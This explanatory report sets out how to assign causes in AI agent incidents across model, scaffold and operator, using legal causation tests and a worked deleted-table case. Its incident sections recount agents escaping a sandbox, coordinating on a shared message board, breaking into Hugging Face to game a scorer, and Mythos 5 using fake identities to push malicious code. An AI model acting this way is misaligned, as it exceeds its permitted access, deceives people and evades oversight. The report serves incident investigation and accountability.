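# Assigning causes in AI agent incidents when the model, the scaffold and the operator all contributed

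## The parties, the kinds of causal claim, and a worked case

An AI agent is a software system in which a trained AI model, usually a large language model, carries out a task by acting on a computer, such as by editing files, running commands, sending messages or changing databases. Sometimes an agent does damage, such as deleting records that a business needs or sending private data to a stranger. The possible causes usually include the model's behaviour, the software around the model and the choices of whoever put the agent to work. The methods for working out what caused the damage come mostly from law and the philosophy of causation, where people have long debated harms with several causes.

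*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an engineer may rewrite a prompt, repair a tool or retrain a model depending on the cause assigned. The assigned cause can also affect who has to account for the failure when different people own different parts of the system. If a company blames the model for a failure that came from a password that gave too much access, it may switch models and leave the password's access unchanged.

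### What an agent is made of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as repeating three steps: plan how to make progress, act with the tools available, and observe the outcome. In a coding agent, the model reads the task and writes a command. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next command. The model only produces such output, and other software carries out any command to delete a file.

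*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. This changes where an investigator has to look, because the person who would have typed the command, and might have hesitated, is no longer there. The index also counts a system as an agent only if it can handle under-specified instructions, an ability that carries its own risk. For example, a model told to remove "unused" tables from a database has to decide which tables are unused.

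The model is the trained AI system that chooses the agent's actions, and the developer is the organisation that trained it. The developer controls the training data and learning methods, and so controls the model's tendencies wherever anyone uses it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that a problem at this level can underlie a whole class of incidents.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives at every use), the tools, the permission checks, the memory, the sandbox that isolates the agent from other systems, and the hooks that let people monitor the agent. Reid and colleagues divide this software into a "harness" that runs the loop and a "scaffold" that adds tools and memory, but assigning causes doesn't require that distinction. Scaffold faults are easy to mistake for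 model faults. Ezell and colleagues describe a software agent that fails to correct a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages from the terminal. Someone who saw only the uncorrected bug would probably blame the model.

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its task, its access and its oversight. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week test of agents in a live laboratory environment, calls this party the "owner" and the supplier of the model the "provider". In its account, the provider shapes the agent through training and system-level constraints, while the owner does so through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets an agent rewrite its own instruction files. An investigator who finds a bad instruction in such a system therefore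 has to find out who wrote it, including whether the agent did so itself on an earlier day.

The term "AI agent" has different meanings, which can mislead readers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it for the coordinating wrapper alone, excluding the language-model provider and the tools. Under that definition, "the agent caused the loss" means that roughly what this report calls the scaffold caused it. In everyday usage, it means that the whole assembly did, which gives an engineer very little information.

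### Components and parties

The model, the scaffold and the operator's conduct are the components in which to look for a cause, and the parties are the people and companies behind them. One company may be behind all three, if it trains the model, builds the scaffold and runs the agent on its own systems. Or there may be a different company behind each, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The model was Anthropic's and the deployment ran through Cursor, a coding tool, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Such splits are common. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so the company whose name is on an agent often did not train its model.

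What a party knows about an agent system depends partly on which components it owns. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) follows the supply chain from developer to deployer to user and finds that no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works. It concludes that assigning every duty to one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this a "many-hands problem" and finds it most difficult in the case of tool makers. The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems, and an outside company that maintains a tool the agent depends on is often neither. The cause of an incident can therefore lie in a component whose maker falls outside the Act's main categories.

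*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* concentrates the burden more. It gives the wrapper the ultimate responsibility for shielding the end user from harm, and the end user the final responsibility for using the chain of services. The two positions disagree about who ought to answer for harm, but neither helps an engineer find out what broke.

### Four questions in one phrase

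Someone who writes "the cause was the model" could be answering any of these:

1. What produced the harm?
2. Who is answerable for it?
3. Which cause should the report name first?
4. What should change?

One phrase can combine different kinds of causal claim because the word "cause" has several uses. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists three: making predictions and giving recipes for producing outcomes, explaining past events, and fixing the extent of someone's responsibility. An incident report needs all three, and explanation involves two separate tasks, finding every condition that produced the harm and choosing one of them for the summary. John Stuart Mill took the cause to be the whole complex of conditions required for the outcome, which is a reasonable answer for the first task but doesn't help with choosing a condition for the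 summary.

The same entry explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer can owe compensation for what an employee did, and a person who causes harm may owe nothing if the law does not treat the conduct as unlawful or as a source of liability. Only human beings and bodies with legal personality, such as companies, can be legally responsible, so a model can be a cause of a loss but cannot be legally responsible for it. The law also limits which factual causes a party must answer for. Lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes factual and proximate cause as very different requirements.

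The third question is about the lead cause, the one a report's summary names first or calls the root cause. Choosing it requires a list of causes and some view of what the readers need. The fourth is about what would help in future, and one incident can have several good answers, with different parties responsible for acting on them. Ezell and colleagues consider an agent that sends private data to a stranger because of malicious text on a web page. Better screening of the agent's input would help, and so would keeping the agent away from websites known to carry such text.

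Suppose a scaffold supplier announces that "the root cause was the customer's credentials". That may well be a true answer to the first question, but readers will also take it as an answer to the second, and the supplier has given no argument for that.

### Cause, condition, omission, counterfactual

A condition is anything that was so when the harm happened, however long it had been so. A cause is a condition that helped produce the harm. A counterfactual is a statement about how things would have gone if some fact had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. This idea is hard to apply when a harm had more than enough causes, and lawyers have a second test for such cases, the NESS test.

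An omission is a failure to do something that might have prevented the harm. In the standard example, a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but most people count only the gardener's failure as a cause. Philosophers disagree about whether that judgement is about causation or about what is worth mentioning. Omissions are common in agent incidents because a missing safeguard is an omission.

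Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a cause is. Some say causes are events, and others say they are facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, those who work with causal models often take causes to be the values of variables. This third view is the most convenient for incident work, because a command, a standing permission and a missing check can all be described as values of variables.

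### The deleted-table case

A software company keeps its customers' records in a production database, the live one that its business runs on. An employee asks a coding agent to do some tidying, including removing unused tables. The agent deletes a table that no code in the project folder mentions, but a billing program stored elsewhere still reads that table every month.

The case is invented but plausible, since Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze. A contributor is any condition in the model, the scaffold or the operator's conduct that is a candidate cause. Six contributors were present in the invented case.

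| Symbol | What was so (value 1) | The alternative (value 0) | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | The model deletes without checking whether anything uses the table | The model checks, finds the billing program and leaves the table alone | Model |
| C | The operator's credentials reach production | The credentials reach only a test copy | Operator |
| T | The operator's task asks for the removal of unused tables | The task does not mention tables | Operator |
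| P | The scaffold's system prompt asks for the same | The system prompt does not mention tables | Scaffold |
| G | The scaffold has no confirmation step | The scaffold holds each deletion until an approval arrives | Scaffold |
| R | The operator's reviewer setting approves everything | A person reads each request and refuses this one | Operator |

R concerns the single reviewing system to which the operator sends approval requests from all its software. The operator has set that system to approve every request, and the setting exists whether or not this particular scaffold ever sends one.

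In words, the company loses the table if the model deletes without checking, and the credentials reach production, and the task or the system prompt asks for the removal, and the confirmation step is missing or the reviewer setting approves everything. "Or" includes the case where both are true. In symbols:

loss = V AND C AND (T OR P) AND (G OR R)

This is a structural equation, a formula that gives the value of one effect in terms of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill. The level of the flame equals the level of the gas multiplied by the igniter, where the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if nobody does. With the igniter at 0 the product is 0 and there is no flame, however high the gas. AND works like that multiplication, and OR takes the larger of two values, so the same equation in arithmetic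 is:

loss = V × C × max(T, P) × max(G, R)

When all six variables are 1, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the table is lost. The six binary variables have 64 possible combinations, and nine of them give a loss. V and C must both be 1, combined with any of three of the four settings of T and P and any of three of the four settings of G and R (3 × 3 = 9).

McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that a structural equation gives the result of changing something on its right-hand side, but not the result of changing its left-hand side. If a disk failure had destroyed the table first, the operator's credentials would still have given the same access. Such a change, which sets one variable directly and leaves the workings of the rest alone, is called an intervention. In the grill example, forcing the flame to low while the knob is at high produces rare meat but leaves the gas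 level high.

We define a counterfactual about the case by an intervention. "If the scaffold had had a confirmation step" means setting G to 0 and leaving the other five variables exactly as they were. The credentials therefore stay as broad as they were, even though a company careful enough to buy such a scaffold might also have issued narrower ones. Narrowing them too would change two variables and attribute the result to one.

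Each variable must also take exactly one value at a time, and different variables must stand for things that could vary separately. V therefore stands for how the model handled deletion requests on the day, which could have been the same had nobody made one. If V meant only that a deletion took place, it could not be 1 unless somebody had asked for a deletion, so it could not vary separately from T and P.

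The equation leaves out some of the conditions the loss depended on. The grill needs oxygen, which the model of the grill assumes is present. The deleted-table equation likewise assumes that the database was running and that the agent could connect to it. It also leaves out backups, because "loss" here means that the table is gone from production. A good backup would have reduced the harm without changing any of the six values.

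The equation also does not show who owns each variable, so it stays the same when ownership changes. If three companies are involved, the developer owns V, the scaffold supplier owns P and G, and the operator owns C, T and R. If the operator wrote its own scaffold, it owns five of the six, and if it also trained the model, it owns all of them.

The equation can be assumed in an invented case, but an investigator of an actual incident has to argue for both the six values and the way they combine. That includes questions such as whether the model would have deleted anything because of the system prompt alone, or whether a human reviewer would have refused.

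## Establishing what happened and what the evidence can show

### Fixing the event to be explained

An investigator has to decide what the incident was before looking for its causes. In the deleted-table case, the harm could be that the table vanished from production, that the company could not bill its customers that month, or that it lost the records for good. The equation given earlier explains only the table's disappearance. Permanent loss needs one more condition, the lack of a working backup. If B is 1 when there is no working backup and 0 when there is one, then:

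permanent loss = V × C × max(T, P) × max(G, R) × B

The lack of a backup therefore contributed to one harm but is irrelevant to another, although the facts about the company are the same.

An explanation also needs an expected course of events to compare with the actual one. If the question is why the agent deleted the billing table instead of leaving it alone, the obvious answer is that the model didn't check (V). If the question is why the deletion hit production instead of a test copy, the answer is the credentials (C). Someone who expected the same deletion to wait for approval will point to the missing confirmation step (G). Recording where the expectation came from helps if somebody later disputes the finding, because a written instruction carries more weight than an unspoken assumption.

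The investigator also chooses what period to examine. Suppose the operator issued the credentials in January, set the reviewer to approve everything in March, and ran the agent one afternoon in June. An investigator who examines only that afternoon will probably treat the credentials and the reviewer setting as background. The model did almost everything that happened that afternoon, so it will look like the cause. Going back to January brings two of the operator's decisions into view. The end date matters too, because an investigator who stops at the deletion won't ask why the company took three weeks to notice it. A workable rule is to go back to when the oldest suspected contributor arose, and to say so if the records don't reach that far.

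Two incidents from July 2026 have enough public documentation to try this on.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, contains the fullest timeline. OpenAI had trained the models, built the software around them and run the test, so it was the developer, the scaffold supplier and the operator.

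The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox with no direct internet access and left out the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. Many of the agents shared one Artifactory credential.

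The trouble started in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared credential allowed all of this without a break-in. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a weakness in Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

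On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents kept using their administrator access for another week, until their traffic took Artifactory down late on 4 July.

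On 5 July responders found the compromise and took Artifactory offline. Over that day and the next they removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the weakness the agents had used and brought up a rebuilt copy. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognize the significance of the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board in the rebuilt store. Two days later one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents combined exposed credentials with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software and began running commands on its production servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers (server processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. METR,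 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a research organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI did not know any of this was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July an alert went off about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While following it up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same intruder.

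Every component contributed. The research model that did most of the work had been trained to be persistent, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task. In the scaffold, a package store that all the agents could write to gave them a way to communicate and a way out. As operator, OpenAI set the tasks, gave agents very large reasoning budgets, let the June run continue and restarted the evaluations in July. Outside the company, Artifactory and Hugging Face's software had unknown weaknesses, and some users had left credentials publicly accessible.

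The unsolvable tasks probably mattered a good deal. No model had ever answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR cites a higher estimate from the benchmark's authors, that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Both figures can be right only if models got correct answers to some impossible tasks by an unintended route.

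OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long tasks and messages between agents. This list comes from a chapter on lessons for alignment (getting models to act as intended), and it omits the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, which are both in OpenAI's own timeline. Quoting the list as "the causes of the incident" therefore leaves out the decisions of the people who were watching. OpenAI does concede that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is reviewing its response processes separately.

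The choice of start date can have the same effect:

| If the investigation starts on | It adds these contributors |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents' actions against Hugging Face, the exposed credentials, the weaknesses in Hugging Face's software |
| 7 July | The restart, the unsolvable tasks in the new runs, the new message board |
| 26 June | The agents' administrator access, the advice that the run need not stop, the limited repair of 5 and 6 July |
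| 8 May | The message board in training, the internal team's sighting of it |

OpenAI's table of key events goes back further, to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory. An investigation that ended on 13 July would also miss the week that passed before OpenAI found out.

Something isn't a cause just because it was in view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs launched from 7 July onwards, so stopping the June run would not by itself have stopped them. Stopping it might have led someone to take the message board seriously before the restart, but that claim about how people would have reacted needs separate evidence.

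### The AISI test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. AISI tested seven models across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

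Before the agents acted, AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models, and it writes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It did not specifically tell the agents not to exploit the open internet or deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

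AISI had also misconfigured some of the task prompts. In those runs, the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The misconfiguration can't explain every case, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation, although such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

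AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also took part in the Hugging Face attack. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one agent. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Because an earlier run partly shaped some of the later ones, an investigator can't treat the 122 runs as independent trials.

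The harm is less obvious here than in the Hugging Face case, because AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted. Ezell and colleagues adopt the OECD definitions, under which an incident leads to harm and a hazard plausibly could. The AISI case mainly requires an explanation of what the agents tried to do, though what stopped them is also worth recording. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant.

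The two incidents also differ in how the expected behavior was set. METR reports that the ExploitGym agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, so they broke a written rule. The AISI agents mostly departed from what AISI had assumed a well-trained model would do. Both count as departures, but a developer could more easily dispute the AISI one.

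AISI's early account dealt largely with the set-up of the test. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) added the model's failure to act as intended as a contributor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that failure in simulated replications. AISI still holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. An investigator can accept both findings, since a fault in the model doesn't remove the fault in the environment.

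### Which records bear on which cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how people built the agent and include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding code. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular use. For example, a customer-support agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests keeps it from looking up the customer's orders. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does.

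System factors predispose an agent to fail, contextual factors trigger the failure, and the cognitive error comes last, closest to the harm. Someone who stops at "the agent misunderstood the request" therefore still has to ask why it misunderstood. A factor can fit more than one category. For example, a reward function is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor wherever it best helps people find a fix.

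They also name the records an investigator needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Applied to the July incidents, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| Factor | Example | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task | Training data, reward records, access to the model |
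| Contextual | A faulty prompt made the AISI challenge look unsolvable | The exact prompt for each run, tool permissions, network settings |
| Cognitive | ExploitGym agents expected a check that OpenAI had not built | Activity logs, including the model's written reasoning |

In the deleted-table case, the activity log would show whether the model looked for other users of the table before deleting it (V). The system documentation would contain the system prompt (P) and show whether there was a confirmation step (G), and the tool information would show what the credentials could access (C). The reviewer setting (R) is harder to find because the scaffold never sent an approval request, so the agent's log has no trace of the reviewing system. The investigator has to think to ask the operator for that system's settings.

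The framework does not cover decisions that people make during an incident. The advice of 27 June, for example, was neither a design choice nor a task, tool or information given to the agent. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, has levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences, where the advice would fit. Investigators who use the agent framework should probably add a similar level and the records it needs, such as alert histories, on-call messages and the approval to restart.

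Much of this material is sensitive, and Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually leave out information such as a model's written reasoning. They therefore make separate recommendations on what an incident report should include and on what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask. Even a long report can omit basic information, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt its agents received.

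### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period for them to investigate as 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the investigators could examine, as they saw only one transcript from before the Artifactory rebuild of 6 July. The terms of the investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, how the behaviour arose, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. METR could therefore say a lot about what the agents did but very little about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

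The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. On the first two visits the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, picked by a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the board. This was clearly better, but METR's analysis still covers only agents that used the board at some point, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Such a sample can show how agents behaved once they had found the board, but not how they differed from the agents that never did, which an investigator would want to know to explain why they joined.

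Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. METR found that it had missed a large amount of data for one draft figure and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which could make the agents' conduct look better than it was. METR saw no specific case of it lying but was not confident of detecting one. Without AI, METR would have had to read far less, because people could not have covered this much material in six days.

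Agents had also altered some of the records, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The order of events matters for assigning causes because an act can't have caused something that happened before it.

The evidence doesn't establish what ended the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but that can't fully explain it, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had all stopped at about 01:30 the day before. METR thinks an outside process probably killed those agents but doesn't know what it was.

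OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts. METR writes that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. It stands by its findings, but admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting.

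The two reports are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, and METR relied on OpenAI's statements for matters such as the rebuild of Artifactory. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

By September the incident had reached the US Senate, where Chris Painter stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The two published accounts differ on the agents' motive, meaning the goal the agents gave for their actions in their written reasoning.

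OpenAI believes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, and that they inferred Hugging Face might host some. This fits what OpenAI saw in training, where most cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the main board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. Instead they looked for a way to fool the scorer and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

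METR's figures give this view some support. METR had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour on 11 July. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Most agents showed both interests, so these counts hardly help to decide between the two accounts. When the AI picked a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. For instance, an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them.

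The better evidence is that the agents already had the answers, so an agent that only wanted a correct answer would have had no need to attack anyone. It might still have wanted a solution by the intended route, which would satisfy even a strict scorer, but many agents were already confident that their task had no such solution. METR's account is therefore more likely for most of the agents, though some had only a vague hope of finding something useful. OpenAI's report describes models trying to trick the evaluator, but it doesn't give this as the reason for the intrusion.

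The list of contributors depends on whether OpenAI's or METR's account is right. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face because they might find solutions online. METR says they kept going after they had the answers because of a mistaken belief about the scorer, which came from a published paper. METR's account, unlike OpenAI's, implies that agents that knew how the scorer really worked would mostly have submitted their answers and stopped.

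A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of its motive. In the AISI case, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The transcript shows what the model wrote before it acted, but the investigator still has to find out whether it would have acted differently if it had believed the people were real.

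### The access a root-cause investigation needs

Finding that out requires querying the model, but METR could not query the main one because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct test of either account.

METR had set out what a full investigation would need shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the requirements, which go well beyond what METR then received:

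| Access METR asks for | What it had in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and reproducing the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| AI classifiers run over the training data, to count similar behaviour | None, as the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
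| Ideally, ablations: removing parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes | None |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and accepts that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The training evidence is the largest omission. OpenAI reports that probing of off-limits systems became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model, and that some of this behaviour earned reward. If so, an important contributor existed before the July test. For now, that finding rests on OpenAI's review of its own records.

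## Testing whether each contributor was a cause

Once the investigator knows the value of each variable and how the variables combine, they can test each contributor in turn. Lawyers and philosophers usually begin with the but-for test, under which a condition is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

### The but-for test

The test needs a definite alternative to what happened. The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, take a driver who was ten miles over the speed limit. Without the speeding, how fast would the driver have been going, or would the driver have been playing golf instead? The practical solution in law is to reverse only the condition in question, which is what an intervention on the deleted-table equation does. Setting one variable to 0 and keeping the other five at 1 gives these results:

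| Set to 0 | Loss equation | Table lost? | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (the model deletes without checking) | 0 × 1 × max(1, 1) × max(1, 1) = 0 | No | Yes |
| C (the credentials reach production) | 1 × 0 × max(1, 1) × max(1, 1) = 0 | No | Yes |
| T (the task asks for the removal) | 1 × 1 × max(0, 1) × max(1, 1) = 1 | Yes | No |
| P (the system prompt asks for the removal) | 1 × 1 × max(1, 0) × max(1, 1) = 1 | Yes | No |

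Only V and C pass the test. The employee's instruction and the system prompt each fail because the other contained the same request.

T and P are duplicative causes, meaning that both operated and each was enough without the other. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, though either would have destroyed it alone. Neither fire passes the but-for test, so an investigator who relied on that test would wrongly conclude that neither caused the loss.

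The same thing can happen in an incident report. Suppose three companies are involved, and the scaffold supplier owns P and G. The missing confirmation step (G) also fails the but-for test, for reasons that need separate treatment. The report then attributes no but-for cause to the supplier, although the supplier instructed the agent in the system prompt to remove unused tables and its software ran the deletion without asking anyone. The operator is still accountable for the credentials, but the report leaves out its instruction.

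Whether a mistake counts as a cause also depends on whether someone else made the same one. If the system prompt had not mentioned tables, T would have passed the test. If a second agent with a different model and separate credentials had deleted the table at the same moment, V and C would have failed too, and by this test nothing would have caused the deletion.

Redundancy like this is probably common in real incidents. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had found 14 users' credentials. If several of those credentials would each have given the agents the access they used, none of those users' lapses passes the but-for test.

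A few courts still require the test. Wright and Puppe cite the US Supreme Court in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), though that court hinted at possible exceptions. Others have tried to fix the test.

### Repairs that don't work

The most popular repair is to describe the harm in more detail. If the harm is that the house was "destroyed by two fires", it would not have happened without the first fire. Likewise, T becomes a but-for cause of "the deletion of the table by an agent with two instructions to delete it". Wright and Puppe point out that this assumes the answer and writes it into the description. The same method would make a victim's hat a cause of "the death of a person wearing a hat". Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, observe that a pedestrian's gravity slightly changes the path of a passing bullet. If the harm is the shooting victim's death described in full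 detail, the pedestrian is one of its causes.

Another repair is to test the duplicates together. Without T and P there is no deletion, so the pair passes. German lawyers have a formula for this, which counts each of several conditions as a cause if any one of them could be absent without changing the result, but they couldn't all be absent. But the formula lets any condition join the group, even an irrelevant one. Suppose the group is T, P and the name of the project folder. The table would still be gone if any one of the three had been absent, but not if all three had been, so the formula counts the folder's name as a cause.

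Some courts use phrases such as "substantial factor" or "material contribution" instead. Wright and Puppe say these phrases are labels for an unexplained conclusion. Incident reports often use "contributing factor" in the same way, so readers should ask what test the author used.

### From INUS to NESS

A better repair starts from Mill's idea that the full cause of an event is a set of conditions. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher Mackie considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't sufficient for the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It wasn't necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was sufficient. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, "an insufficient but necessary part" of a condition that is itself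 unnecessary but sufficient.

In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result if, for some X and Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for the result, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. To apply this to the deleted table, let N stand for the fact that no approval step stopped the deletion. N is the whole bracket (G OR R) from the loss equation, and how G and R share that role is a question for later. The company loses the table exactly when this is true:

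(T and V and C and N) or (P and V and C and N)

If A is T, then X is "V and C and N" and Y is the whole second bracket. T is therefore an INUS condition of the loss, and so is P.

This still doesn't make T a cause on Mackie's account. For A to be a cause, Mackie also requires that every sufficient set in Y that doesn't contain A was absent on the occasion. The second bracket was fully present and doesn't contain T, so T fails, and P fails in the same way. V and C pass because they are in both brackets. The but-for test gives the same verdicts.

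Mackie accepts this. He thinks that if two bullets go through a man's heart at once, people would hesitate to say that either caused the death, and that they are free to decide whether to add a rule for such cases. Wright and Puppe, replying to a similar remark by Lewis, write instead that almost everyone regards each duplicate as a cause.

Two legal scholars had already gone further than Mackie. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), applied the idea of a necessary part of a sufficient set directly to particular events. Richard Wright developed their test and gave it its present name, NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The definition in Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, comes to this:

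*A condition was a cause of a result if and only if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result.*

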